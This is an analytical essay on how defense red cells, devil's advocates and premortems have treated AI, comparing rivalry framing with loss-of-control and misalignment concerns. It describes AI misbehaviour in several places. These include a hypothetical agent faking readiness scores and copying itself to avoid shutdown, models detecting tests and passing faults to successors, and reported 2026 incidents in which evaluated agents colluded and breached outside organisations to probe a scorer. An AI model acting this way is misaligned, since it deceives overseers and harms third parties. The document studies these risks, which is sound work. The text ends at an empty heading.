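# Red-Cell and Devil's-Advocacy Exercises on the Future of AI in Defense

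## What red cells, devil's advocates and premortems are

Defense and intelligence organisations use red-cell and devil's-advocacy exercises to find faults in their own thinking. Staffs have used them on war plans and threat estimates for decades, and officials and researchers have recently begun applying them to expectations about advanced artificial intelligence. The four main methods are the contrarian team, the devil's advocate, the premortem and adversary role-play.

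One assumption can illustrate how red cells, devil's advocates and premortems differ. Suppose a defense planner writes that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, will gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. A plan based on this assumption will probably prioritize speed over most other things.

A contrarian team would ask what has to be true for the sentence to hold. It would ask why the advantage would last if a rival could steal the finished system or build its own a few months later. It would also ask why the state would gain the advantage at all, since the planner has assumed, without writing it down, that whoever builds AGI can make it do what they want.

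A devil's advocate would argue as well as she could that the first state to reach AGI ends up worse off, whatever she privately thought. In a premortem, the facilitator would tell the planning group that the year is 2035, their country reached AGI first, and the plan failed badly. Each person would then have to explain why. An adversary role-player would play the Chinese leadership and work out what it might do on learning that the United States was a year away from AGI. It might sabotage data centres, try to steal the system, or offer a deal. It might also not react, because it never saw AGI as the main goal.

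The role-player's list contains only government actions. The other three methods allow someone to suggest that the AI system itself is the problem, though no one may do so.

### How each method works

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone make a better-informed decision or produce a more robust piece of work. The ministry uses "red team" to mean a group that rigorously analyses and challenges its own side's plans, ideas and assumptions.

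The assumptions check is one of the simpler techniques in the handbook. Reviewers mark the assumptions a written plan states, then look for unstated ones, using phrases such as "typically", "experience has shown" and "would have to be" as clues. For each assumption, they ask how valid it is and what happens if it is wrong. Applied to the planner's sentence about AGI, the check should reveal the assumptions that AGI arrives as a recognisable event, that rivals can't close the gap, and that the winner can direct what it has built. If the last assumption is wrong, the plan is worse than useless, but no phrase in the sentence points to it, so a reviewer has to think of it unaided.

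Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they agree with the argument. The term comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V introduced an official in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In the ministry's version, the advocate waits until a plan exists, then argues that it will fail and explains why. The ministry prefers to give the role to a team member who took little part in writing the plan, and to rotate it. It also warns that a token challenge can leave planners more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested.

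Sincere dissent comes from someone who actually holds the minority view. American intelligence staff saw early that assigned dissent is different. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, recounts how one general proposed in 1974 to attach an "artificial" dissent, labelled as such, to estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. Some officials the staff consulted objected that everyone would know the advocate was only playing a part.

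In a premortem, a group is told to imagine that its plan has already failed and explain why. The ministry breaks this into seven steps. The group assumes a spectacular failure, defines what it looks like, and names its immediate causes, ideally two to six. It works backwards from one cause, event by event, until it reaches an action or decision in its own plan, then does the same for the other causes. Finally, it looks for changes that would break these chains of events.

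The definition of failure matters a great deal in a premortem on AI, because even a proper premortem can miss the AI system itself. If the facilitator defines failure as "China reached AGI first", participants will trace it back to late chip orders and engineers who left for better pay. If failure is "we reached AGI first and regretted it", they might imagine that the operators couldn't shut the system down because by then it ran the supply network, and that the department had connected it before testing finished because the plan tied the deployment date to a rival's progress. That chain ends at a decision the planners can still change.

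Adversary role-play means playing an opponent's part to find out what it might do. The ministry gives this job to a red cell, a team that adopts the viewpoint or persona of an adversary or other key stakeholder. The ministry notes that people often confuse red cells with red teams. A red cell can write the adversary's plans, predict its reactions, or play the enemy in a wargame. The ministry wants the cell to be small, well informed about the opponent's politics, economy, culture and forces, and separate from the home side's planners so that it has no inside knowledge of their intentions.

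A red cell mainly guards against mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons as one's own side does. The ministry's example is Pearl Harbor. American officials knew from intelligence reports that Japan's leaders thought an attack on the United States was risky and doubted they could win a long war. The officials concluded that Japan wouldn't take the risk, but Japan's leaders weighed it differently and attacked.

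The CIA uses "red cell" differently. Director George Tenet created the agency's Red Cell the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it writes deliberately contrarian analysis. Clement (2021), a former senior manager, describes its role in *Impact of Intelligence Integration on CIA Analysis* as challenging assumptions, offering alternative perspectives and imagining unusual scenarios. In British terms that is closer to a red team. A reader who sees "red cell" on a document therefore has to check whether its writers were imitating an opponent or challenging their own colleagues.

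### Red teaming of networks and of AI models

Most people who encounter the term "red teaming" today do so in computing. The Cyber Scheme (2026), a British body for security testers, defines it as mimicking an attack designed to evade detection, in order to test an organisation's defences. The Cyber Scheme blames confusion among clients who commission such work on a lack of standard definitions and a belief that red teaming is simply "better" than penetration testing, which is the search for exploitable holes in a system.

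The term "red teaming" now most often refers to testing AI models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition of this practice as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. For a chatbot, this usually means trying to get it to produce incorrect or harmful output. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

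They think the field has lost some of red teaming's original purpose, which was to question a project before anyone built it. In their account, red teaming began with Prussian war games and later included Cold War simulations and the unit that Israeli intelligence set up after 1973 to argue the opposite case. They would have a red team ask at the outset whether a problem needs AI at all, which is much closer to what a defense red team does with a war plan.

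*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), by contrast, treats AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming and criticises AI teams for speculating about threats without grounding them in real-world threat intelligence. This is sensible advice for testers with a live system and limited time, but it would be poor advice for an assumption-testing team, which exists partly to think about dangers that no intelligence report contains yet. A planner also can't use a model's clean test result, however thorough the test, to decide whether finishing first in a race to AGI is worth it.

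### Why a plan can survive a wargame on a false premise

In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) sorts the faults that red teams look for into biases, blind spots and unevaluated assumptions. Gerber, a RAND researcher, served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East.

The sentence about AGI could contain all three faults. Planners in Washington who see AGI as the decisive prize may take it for granted that Beijing does too, which is a bias called mirror-imaging. Gerber attributes blind spots to organisational silos. If the people who know how AI systems go wrong work in laboratories that the planning staff never visits, the planners may not hear about those failures. The unexamined assumption is that whoever builds AGI can direct it. Gerber considers assumptions of this kind the most dangerous of the three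 faults because whole plans depend on them.

A wargame can't test the assumptions written into its rules, which weakens the common reply that the military already runs plenty of wargames. CART's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), from a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany, describes a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare, run on rules, data and procedures, in which players on opposing sides make decisions that affect events and then face the results. Suppose the designers of an AGI wargame give whichever side builds AGI first a permanent bonus in weapons production. Players can learn a good deal about how to finish first and what a desperate opponent does in the last months. They can't learn whether the advantage would last, because the rules make it permanent. The system also can't escape its owner's control unless the rules allow for it.

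According to Gerber, a wargame tests a plan against an adversary's moves to find weaknesses in its execution, while red teaming questions the reasoning behind it. Gerber reports that in 2013, Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but struggled to use them, because nobody had ordered contingency plans and no rule required the staff to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. A former member of the team chose these two examples afterwards, so they don't show how often it was right, but they do show that a sound objection can reach planners without changing the plan.

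Another reason to keep the two activities apart is that an organisation that keeps only the imitators will tend to find threats that come from adversaries, which for AI mostly means other states. By Gerber's account, many American commands kept the red cells that imitate adversaries and dropped the red teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning, and the Army closed its red-team school in 2021. *Don't box in the red team* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012) had warned that official doctrine could reduce red teaming to a tool for emulating and understanding the operating environment.

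A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants play roles and respond to an unfolding fictional crisis. It is looser than a rule-bound wargame, and participants can openly object to the premise. The organisers still write the crisis, so it matters who introduced a threat. A designer-supplied threat is one the organisers wrote in before play began, and a participant-raised threat is one that participants bring up unprompted. If the briefing pack contains a rogue AI, the participants' discussion of it reflects the organisers' decision to include it.

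### AGI, misalignment, loss of control and state rivalry

Definitions of AGI differ, so any claim about who will reach it first depends on the definition used. A single system that could draft a campaign plan, write the logistics software for it and check the legal advice, each as well as a competent professional, would be a step towards meeting the definition above. To meet it fully, the system would have to perform as well in most other intellectual work.

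Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intended. For example, a military AI agent ordered to raise readiness scores might learn to edit the readiness database without getting the broken vehicles repaired.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It would happen if commanders discovered the false scores and ordered a shutdown, but the agent had already copied itself to machines they couldn't reach. Misalignment doesn't always lead to loss of control. An agent that fakes its scores but doesn't resist being shut down is misaligned and still under control.

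Specialists disagree about how much the term "loss of control" covers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it keeps attention on catastrophic cases. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that gets around a guardrail technically counts. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, criticize much of the literature for never defining control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

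Nearly any exercise that includes malfunctioning software has raised loss of control under the widest definition, but far fewer have under the catastrophic one. A workable test is whether anyone in the scenario can still switch the system off or correct it.

State-rivalry framing means treating AI chiefly as an instrument or prize in competition between states, above all the United States and China. One example is a briefing that covers only which of the two will field the readiness agent first and what the winner could do with it. This framing draws everyone's attention first to the other government, but it doesn't rule out loss of control. Rivalry may be the reason a government connects a system before testing it, and an exercise that begins with a race can end with a machine that nobody can stop.

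The main question about these AI exercises is whether they have raised loss-of-control or misalignment scenarios that mainstream defense analysis had left out, or have mostly repeated the picture of rivalry between states. Much of the work is classified, so the answer has to come from comparing the published exercises with what that analysis already contained.

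## What defense analysis already said about losing control of AI

Whether an exercise revealed something that ordinary analysis had missed depends on what defense and intelligence analysts had already published, and when. Their documents present AI as a tool that does what its owner wants, a tool that breaks, or an actor with its own aims. A program that miscounts an army's working trucks because of a faulty sensor is an unreliable tool. An agent that edits the readiness database to raise its scores is misaligned, and if it also hides the change from its owners, it is much more like an actor.

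Most documents contain more than one of these views. A busy planner would probably have remembered the ones given the most space.

### From JASON to the National Security Commission, 2017–2021

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. Its study for the Defense Department, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), rejected the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence. The study quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, and replied that such claims seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists.

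JASON reasoned that AGI was a small research area with far more publicity than results. The neural networks behind the recent successes in image recognition and the game of Go might do little to bring it closer, and nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own. JASON also thought the word "autonomy" was confusing people. A South Korean sentry robot could ask an approaching person for a password and shoot if the answer was wrong, but it was only following rules. JASON considered such machines "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

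This argument takes up about two pages of a report of more than sixty. JASON's own worry, that AI was an unreliable tool, gets a six-page chapter. The chapter covers what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. Deep neural networks were weak on these because they could fail in ways that engineers had little feel for and no established methods for handling. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, quotes JASON's warning that this weakness could become a roadblock to the Pentagon's use of AI, especially in lethal systems.

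JASON had considered loss of control and dismissed it, so a contrarian team would have to test that dismissal rather than point out an omission. In 2017 such a team could have asked what evidence would show that a trained network had picked up a goal, and whether anyone was looking for that evidence. The dismissal rested largely on the technology of the day, so it needed rechecking as the technology changed. JASON heard only unclassified briefings, largely from academics, so its report shows what scientists were telling the Pentagon openly and nothing about classified programmes.

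Official strategy in those years treated AI mainly as equipment. The January 2018 National Defense Strategy counted AI and autonomy among the technologies that would let the United States win future wars, according to *The Future of Destruction*, by HDIAC, a Defense Department information centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) introduced members of Congress to AI through its uses in intelligence, logistics, cyberspace, command and vehicles, and noted that algorithms were already speeding up target identification in Iraq and Syria.

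Congress then set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which finished its work in March 2021. NSCAI's *The Final Report* gives its mandate as recommending ways to advance AI to meet the country's security and defense needs. That wording makes AI a means to an end. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) described the commission's effort as a drive for American leadership in a struggle, presumably with China and Russia, to turn advances in AI into weapons.

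The commission took AI's dangers seriously. It listed threats such as malware that mutates to avoid detection, pathogens engineered with AI's help, and attacks that corrupt an AI system's data or trick it into making mistakes. In each case, a hostile government, group or person does the harm, and an American system misbehaves only because an enemy has tampered with it.

American intelligence analysts went slightly further the same year. *Global Trends 2040* (2021), a long-range forecast by the National Intelligence Council, listed runaway AI as an existential risk alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The mention is only a couple of words long and doesn't explain how runaway AI might come about.

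### RAND's five problems, 2025

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI its top recommendation, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. This is a very clear case of state-rivalry framing, in which the main danger is that the other side gets AGI first.

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, offered a broader list in February 2025. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, took it to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee the following month. In his testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, set out these possibilities:

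- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding holes in enemy networks that its owner could win with a first cyber strike.
- AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually, as militaries adopt it widely and old advantages in hiding, precision or centralised command disappear.
- AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to non-experts how to build dangerous weapons.
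- AGI might become an independent actor on the world stage, for example by breaking out of its confinement and operating across cyberspace.
- The race for AGI might itself cause instability, even a war that nobody would otherwise have fought.

In the first three, AI makes a person or government more powerful. The last is about how governments behave while they wait for it. Only the fourth, which RAND elsewhere describes as artificial entities with agency, treats AI as an actor.

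RAND made AI acting on its own one of its five problems, which is much more than a two-word mention in a list. From then on, anyone who followed RAND's work could have known that this was a recognised national security problem. Mitre also told the senators to prepare plans for a loss-of-control scenario and for China getting ahead. Its brief statement describes an AGI that could break out but doesn't explain why it would, so an exercise could still work out how an ordinary programme ends in an escape.

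In November, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that loss of control already featured in a California law, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its work on AGI and global risk broadly agreed that advanced systems could create loss-of-control risks by pursuing misaligned objectives. Participants listed this alongside the spread of weapons of mass destruction and destabilising military and cyber activity.

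### Tool and actor in early 2026

Senior officials' published views may not have changed at the same speed. OpenAI staff interviewed national security leaders and experts for a paper released on 6 February 2026 (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, *AI and International Security*). They thank eighteen people for speaking with them, including a former national security adviser, a former secretary of the Navy and the president of RAND.

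The paper treats AI almost entirely as an instrument or resource of state power. In one worked example, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, until ballistic-missile submarines can no longer rely on hiding. Pruet and colleagues list twelve technical uncertainties that AI companies should help resolve, such as whether computing power will become a decisive national resource and how long secrets will last. None of the twelve concerns whether a government can keep control of its own AI.

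The paper also considers a contest between two nations, one permanently behind in AI. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker nation has little reason to attack. If they arrive abruptly and bring a decisive advantage, the weaker nation may strike first. The leader's AI serves the leader in both cases. Pruet and colleagues mention loss of control in one clause, which summarises someone else's argument that a state losing control of its AI would be an unacceptable threat.

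At least some of the eighteen senior interviewees had thought about losing control of AI. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, complained that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Some interviewees worried about AI taking human judgment out of critical decisions. Pruet and colleagues note that the large AI companies have concentrated on alignment and safety, and turn instead to relations between nations. This division of labour is sensible for one paper, but if whole institutions adopt it, it produces the blind spots that Gerber blames on silos.

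*Off Target* (2026), published six weeks later by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite approach. It is almost entirely about misalignment, which it distinguishes from the unreliability that worried JASON.

Militaries have long experience with unreliable weapons. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, and incidents like this drove decades of investment in testing. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but it can do harm if the system is misaligned, because a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong targets gets better at finding them.

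Ordinary testing may also miss the fault. CNAS describes an agent that learned to run an obstacle course with a coin always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still went to the right-hand end. Until the coin moved, nobody could have told whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to go right. A military system might first face a comparable change in conditions on the first day of a war.

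Newer models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. In some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of good behavior outside tests than it appears to be.

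CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere, partly because enemies deliberately create situations that a system's training never covered. Armed forces also need models that can keep secrets and deceive opponents, so developers who have trained a model to be honest and harmless must find a way to add those abilities without making it deceive its own side.

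CNAS is most concerned about two possibilities, because operators might be unable to reverse them. A model might copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. A misaligned model that helps build later models might also pass its faults on to them, perhaps by generating skewed training data or overlooking problems when it evaluates its successors.

CNAS also notes that critics have called some of the laboratory scenarios unrealistic, and that models had so far misbehaved less seriously in real use than in experiments. CNAS itself judged that as recently as 2025, models lacked the skills and autonomy to escape from reasonably well-secured systems.

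CNAS still frames its argument around rivalry. It considers the Pentagon's urgency appropriate and concludes that the decisive edge will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy doesn't define "alignment", so it's unclear whether the accepted risk includes a model escaping control or only less serious problems. Either way, an assumption-testing team would have had a written judgment to challenge.

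The rivalry view persisted. In August, CNAS (2026) published a study of how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, on the grounds that this question had received less rigorous attention than others. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. CNAS thought misalignment needed more work in March and thought the same of rivalry in August, which is reason to doubt any claim that defense analysts had thoroughly covered either.

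### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*).

OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' cyber skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

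Victims and governments often argue for years over who was behind a cyberattack. In this case, the developer traced the attack to its own agents, and an outside group then examined what the agents had done.

Other cases came out around the same time. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In one case the effects reached 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer (2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*).

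None of these incidents is known to meet Bengio and colleagues' catastrophic definition of loss of control. But the Hugging Face case comes closer than it first appears to. Being able to switch a system off is of limited use if its operators don't know they need to, and for a week after the attack ended, OpenAI didn't know that its agents had probably carried it out.

It is less clear whether the agents had aims of their own. METR's account fits misalignment fairly well, because OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skills and the agents instead targeted the scoring, to another company's detriment. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence about the models' aims, because a faulty set-up was at least part of the cause.

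For judging exercises, the exact label given to the incident matters less than the fact that it was public. By the end of August, the developer and independent investigators had both published accounts of AI agents acting outside their authorisation against a real company. Defense analysts could no longer plausibly treat loss of control as a subject nobody had raised, or one confined to laboratory tests and fiction. An exercise held after that date that opens with agents breaking out of a test and into a company's network is using a scenario that had already been reported.

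Such an exercise could still produce new findings. The published incidents offer little evidence of what a commander would do if the suspect agents were running his supply network during a crisis, or what a government would do if its agents had got into a rival's systems and the rival assumed the government had sent them.

### Three questions for judging an exercise

In Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, the designers introduced the threat, rather than the participants. The briefing pack is the best evidence of who introduced the threat, and an account that separates what players received from what they said is nearly as good.

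Some cases fall in between. Suppose the pack says only that a power grid has failed and that an AI company's newest model has stopped answering its operators. A player who asks whether the model caused the failure has raised a threat, but with a strong hint. The choice of players also matters. An AI safety researcher can be expected to bring up misalignment, so the exercise contributes more when a logistics officer does so unprompted.

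Whether a threat was already in published mainstream analysis should be judged as of the date people played the exercise, since reports can appear months or years later. In 2018, someone who proposed a machine with its own goals was contradicting JASON's stated view. In 2022, the same proposal would have added substance to a brief mention in *Global Trends 2040*. From early 2025, RAND's list included an AI that breaks out and acts independently, and from March 2026, CNAS's paper explained how a model might come to do so and why tests might miss it. By then, AI researchers had been discussing the danger for years. An exercise can therefore bring a familiar idea to a new audience without discovering it, which is still useful if that audience writes war plans.

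An exercise about a familiar threat can still find a new way for it to happen. For example, players might work out that a fleet would keep a suspect logistics system running because it couldn't resupply its ships any other way. The general warning that "AI might break out" doesn't include that detail, so judging the exercise only by its headline threat would miss it.

One way to tell whether the AI in a scenario is an actor with its own aims or a state's instrument is to remove the rival state and see whether the problem remains. Removing China would solve the problem if Chinese hackers had corrupted an American supply agent, but not if the agent had learned to record deliveries that never happened. CNAS warns that a compromised model and a misaligned one can behave alike, so a scenario has to establish the cause before anyone can tell which kind of problem it is. Otherwise, players who came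 to discuss China may well assume that China is responsible.

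## Contrarian teams and the threats they choose

A contrarian team can go wrong in the same way before it starts work if the official who sets it up asks only what China might do. Its findings depend heavily on who writes its brief, who staffs it, what information it sees, what it has to produce and whether anyone has to respond.

Suppose a navy is about to buy an AI agent to run the resupply of its ships, and asks a team to attack the plan. If the brief is "How could an enemy defeat this system?", the team will list threats from enemies. The question "How could this system hurt us?" also lets the team consider the agent itself as a threat. The officer who writes the brief is often the one who wants to buy the system, and may not notice that the first question is narrower.

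Staffing matters because people tend to find what they have trained to look for. Former China analysts would look for Chinese tampering with the agent's training data. An engineer who had built similar agents might ask what this one does when nobody checks the delivery records. Ambitious officers may also be the wrong people to ask. *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (Fayet and Férey, 2023), a study for the French research institute Ifri, cites US Army War College research which found that the most highly rated senior officers were the least likely to try new ideas at work.

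The engineer can pursue her question only if the manufacturer hands over its test logs. Without them, she can give only a general warning that such agents sometimes cheat, which the navy can acknowledge without changing its plans.

The form of a team's product also affects which threats it can present. A one-page memo has room for one surprising claim, but little room for the long chain of small decisions by which a fleet comes to depend on a system that nobody dares switch off. A film could show that chain, but a misaligned supply agent gives the film-maker little to show beyond a room full of servers. Requiring the head of the programme to explain in writing why he rejects a warning at least makes him read it.

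### The CIA Red Cell

The CIA's Red Cell has had a very broad brief. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, says in an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria that CIA director George Tenet told the cell's founders to tell him things that others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. In *Red Cell insider*, an interview in WORLD magazine, a former member recalls Tenet asking for the building's loose cannons and wild thinkers.

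For about a year the cell worked only on terrorism. Tenet then told it to do the same for everything the agency looked at. The former member gives nuclear proliferation, war in the Middle East, terrorism and cyber threats as examples.

According to Clement, the cell consisted mainly of the agency's own analysts, and people from other intelligence agencies have since done tours in it. Insiders know which conclusions their colleagues have stopped questioning. But CIA analysts spend their careers studying foreign governments, armies and terrorist groups. A cell of such people is well placed to ask whether Beijing wants AGI as much as Washington thinks, but probably less so to ask whether an American company can control its own model.

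The cell's best-known product is the short memo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a set of teaching notes for Zenko's book, has students write a one-page alternative analysis modeled on the cell's work. Its example is a March 2010 memo on keeping West European support for the war in Afghanistan, in which the cell warned that counting on public apathy might not be enough. In another memo from early 2010, published by WikiLeaks, the cell considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The cell could evidently treat its own country as the source of a problem, so a memo on losing control of American AI would be consistent with its earlier work.

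Neither memo concerns AI, and neither Clement nor the former member mentions any work on it. The cell may have written about AI many times since without outsiders knowing, because its papers become public only when someone leaks or declassifies them.

### Team B and the more dangerous rival

Marchio describes how William Colby, CIA director during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, proposed a permanent way of challenging the agency's estimates. The proposal led to neither an office to do this nor a directive on when to do it, though Marchio thinks its lessons helped later officials set up the Red Cell. Team B is the best-remembered challenge from those years.

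In 1976 Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts write rival assessments of Soviet forces using the same classified material as the CIA's analysts. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had pressed for the exercise because some of its members suspected the agency of underrating the Soviet Union. There were three panels, but "Team B" usually means the one on Soviet strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. That panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had picked people who already took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the official one.

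The panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. American analysts mostly thought nobody could win a nuclear war and had assumed Soviet leaders agreed. Pipes and his colleagues concluded that Moscow wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. They also expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993, Anne Hessing Cahn, a former official at the US arms control agency, compared these claims with later evidence. The Soviets had 235 Backfire bombers in 1984. Cahn also noted that the panel had found no evidence that the Soviets had fielded a way to detect American submarines other than by sound, but suggested that they might have done so anyway.

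Pipes defended the panel in *Commentary* in 1986, arguing that its real subject was Soviet intentions and doctrine. He thought the CIA had neglected these because it preferred counting weapons and assumed that the Soviets thought about deterrence as Americans did. His defense is partly persuasive, since the panel could be wrong about bomber production and still be right about what Soviet generals believed. But the panel had used its judgments about weapons to support its case about intentions. The Senate intelligence committee had also complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of opinion, as one would expect from the way the organisers chose it.

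Team B's dissent made the Soviet Union look more dangerous, but both sides agreed that the Soviet Union was the threat to study. A modern Team B might insist that China is a year ahead in the race to AGI when official analysts estimate that it is a year behind. The two sides could argue fiercely about this without anyone asking whether either country could control the AI it was building.

The submarine reasoning is a warning for teams that do ask about control. Even if a model can recognise a test, a clean result isn't evidence of hidden bad behaviour. Commanders would be right to stop listening to a team that treats every clean result as proof of a cleverer deception, because nothing could refute its claim.

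### The Stimson Center's Red Cell series

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, publishes a series of articles with the magazine *The National Interest* that is named after the Red Cell. The series aims to challenge assumptions and groupthink in American foreign and security policy. In *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, a Stimson Center paper addressed to the new Trump administration, the technologist David Bray challenges the way Washington writes export controls and other technology rules.

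Bray thinks officials rely too much on general geopolitical analysis and no longer study closely how an adversary might turn a rule against its authors. He gives three examples:

- Iran built a network of front companies to get round controls on dual-use technology between 2015 and 2020, then used it to help other countries do the same.
- Russia marketed its RD-180 rocket engines to European and Asian buyers as carrying fewer restrictions than American technology.
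- China answered American controls on advanced chips by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need.

His remedy is a standing team of people and AI systems that would examine every technology policy before the government issues it. The AI would generate scenarios of abuse and look for suspicious patterns in company registrations, payments and shipping routes. The human members would check that the AI hadn't missed anything new.

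Bray's article treats AI as a tool for the red team and as something for governments to restrict. The threat always comes from a hostile state or group because Bray built that into his question. Evasion of export controls was already well known, as his own examples show, so he adds only a procedure for catching it earlier. Under the test of removing the rival, the article would contain no threat without Iran, Russia, China and their imitators.

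Bray's proposal assumes that the AI on the red team will do its job, and a contrarian could attack that assumption. Gerber warns that AI in military planning can carry over biases from its training data, hide its reasoning, and give confident answers that rest on unchecked assumptions. Bray's human members might catch some of these faults of an unreliable tool, but misalignment would be harder to catch. The government would be asking an AI system to look for weaknesses in the government's restrictions on AI, among other things, and Bray doesn't discuss what would follow if that system had aims of its own.

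This is one article by one author, so it says little about how the rest of the series treats AI.

### Red Team Défense: structure and brief

France's Ministry of Armed Forces dealt with the staffing problem by hiring science-fiction writers. The new team's task was to create futuristic, disruptive scenarios that would help defense innovation, according to *Lancement de l'appel public à la concurrence*, Theatrum Belli's reprint of the official notice inviting bids. Its supervisors were the ministry's innovation agency, the defense staff, the procurement agency, and the directorate for international relations and strategy.

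The ministry launched Red Team Défense in 2019 and first showed its work in December 2020. Fayet and Férey put the budget at more than two million euros and describe five teams:

- The red team of writers, scriptwriters and designers invented the scenarios.
- The blue team came from the ministry.
- The purple team supplied academic expertise.
- The white team gave scientific advice.
- The black team coordinated the project.

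Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who worked on the programme, say in *La Red Team Défense* that the writers had creative freedom and no military experience. The writers' task was to imagine threats to France and its interests between 2030 and 2060. The dates are distant because a ballistic-missile submarine takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty, so one that engineers began designing in 2022 will have to be fit for the conflicts of the 2070s.

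The writers' freedom had limits. Roussié and colleagues describe them as taking on the role of future enemies, and according to ITPro's *French army will employ sci-fi writers to predict cyber threats*, the early plan had them playing hostile states and terrorist groups. This is what a red cell does when the term means a group that plays the adversary. Fayet and Férey note that the French adopted the terms "red cell" and "red team" without keeping the American distinction between them. Writers who start from an enemy's point of view will naturally come up with enemies. An AI system could be one, but a writer would have to think of it as a character rather than as equipment.

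The blue team was another limit. In The Connexion's *French sci fi writers imagine future wars so the army can prepare*, Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the innovation agency, explained that the team gave the work structure and suggested which ideas were worth developing. Roussié and colleagues add that scenarios had to be plausible, because otherwise officers would spend the whole discussion arguing about whether they could happen. This rule is sensible for a ministry that wants useful meetings, but it also excludes surprises that the audience finds implausible given what it already believes. In 2020, many officers would probably have found a scenario about pirates more plausible than one about a self-directed AI.

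### Who or what is the threat

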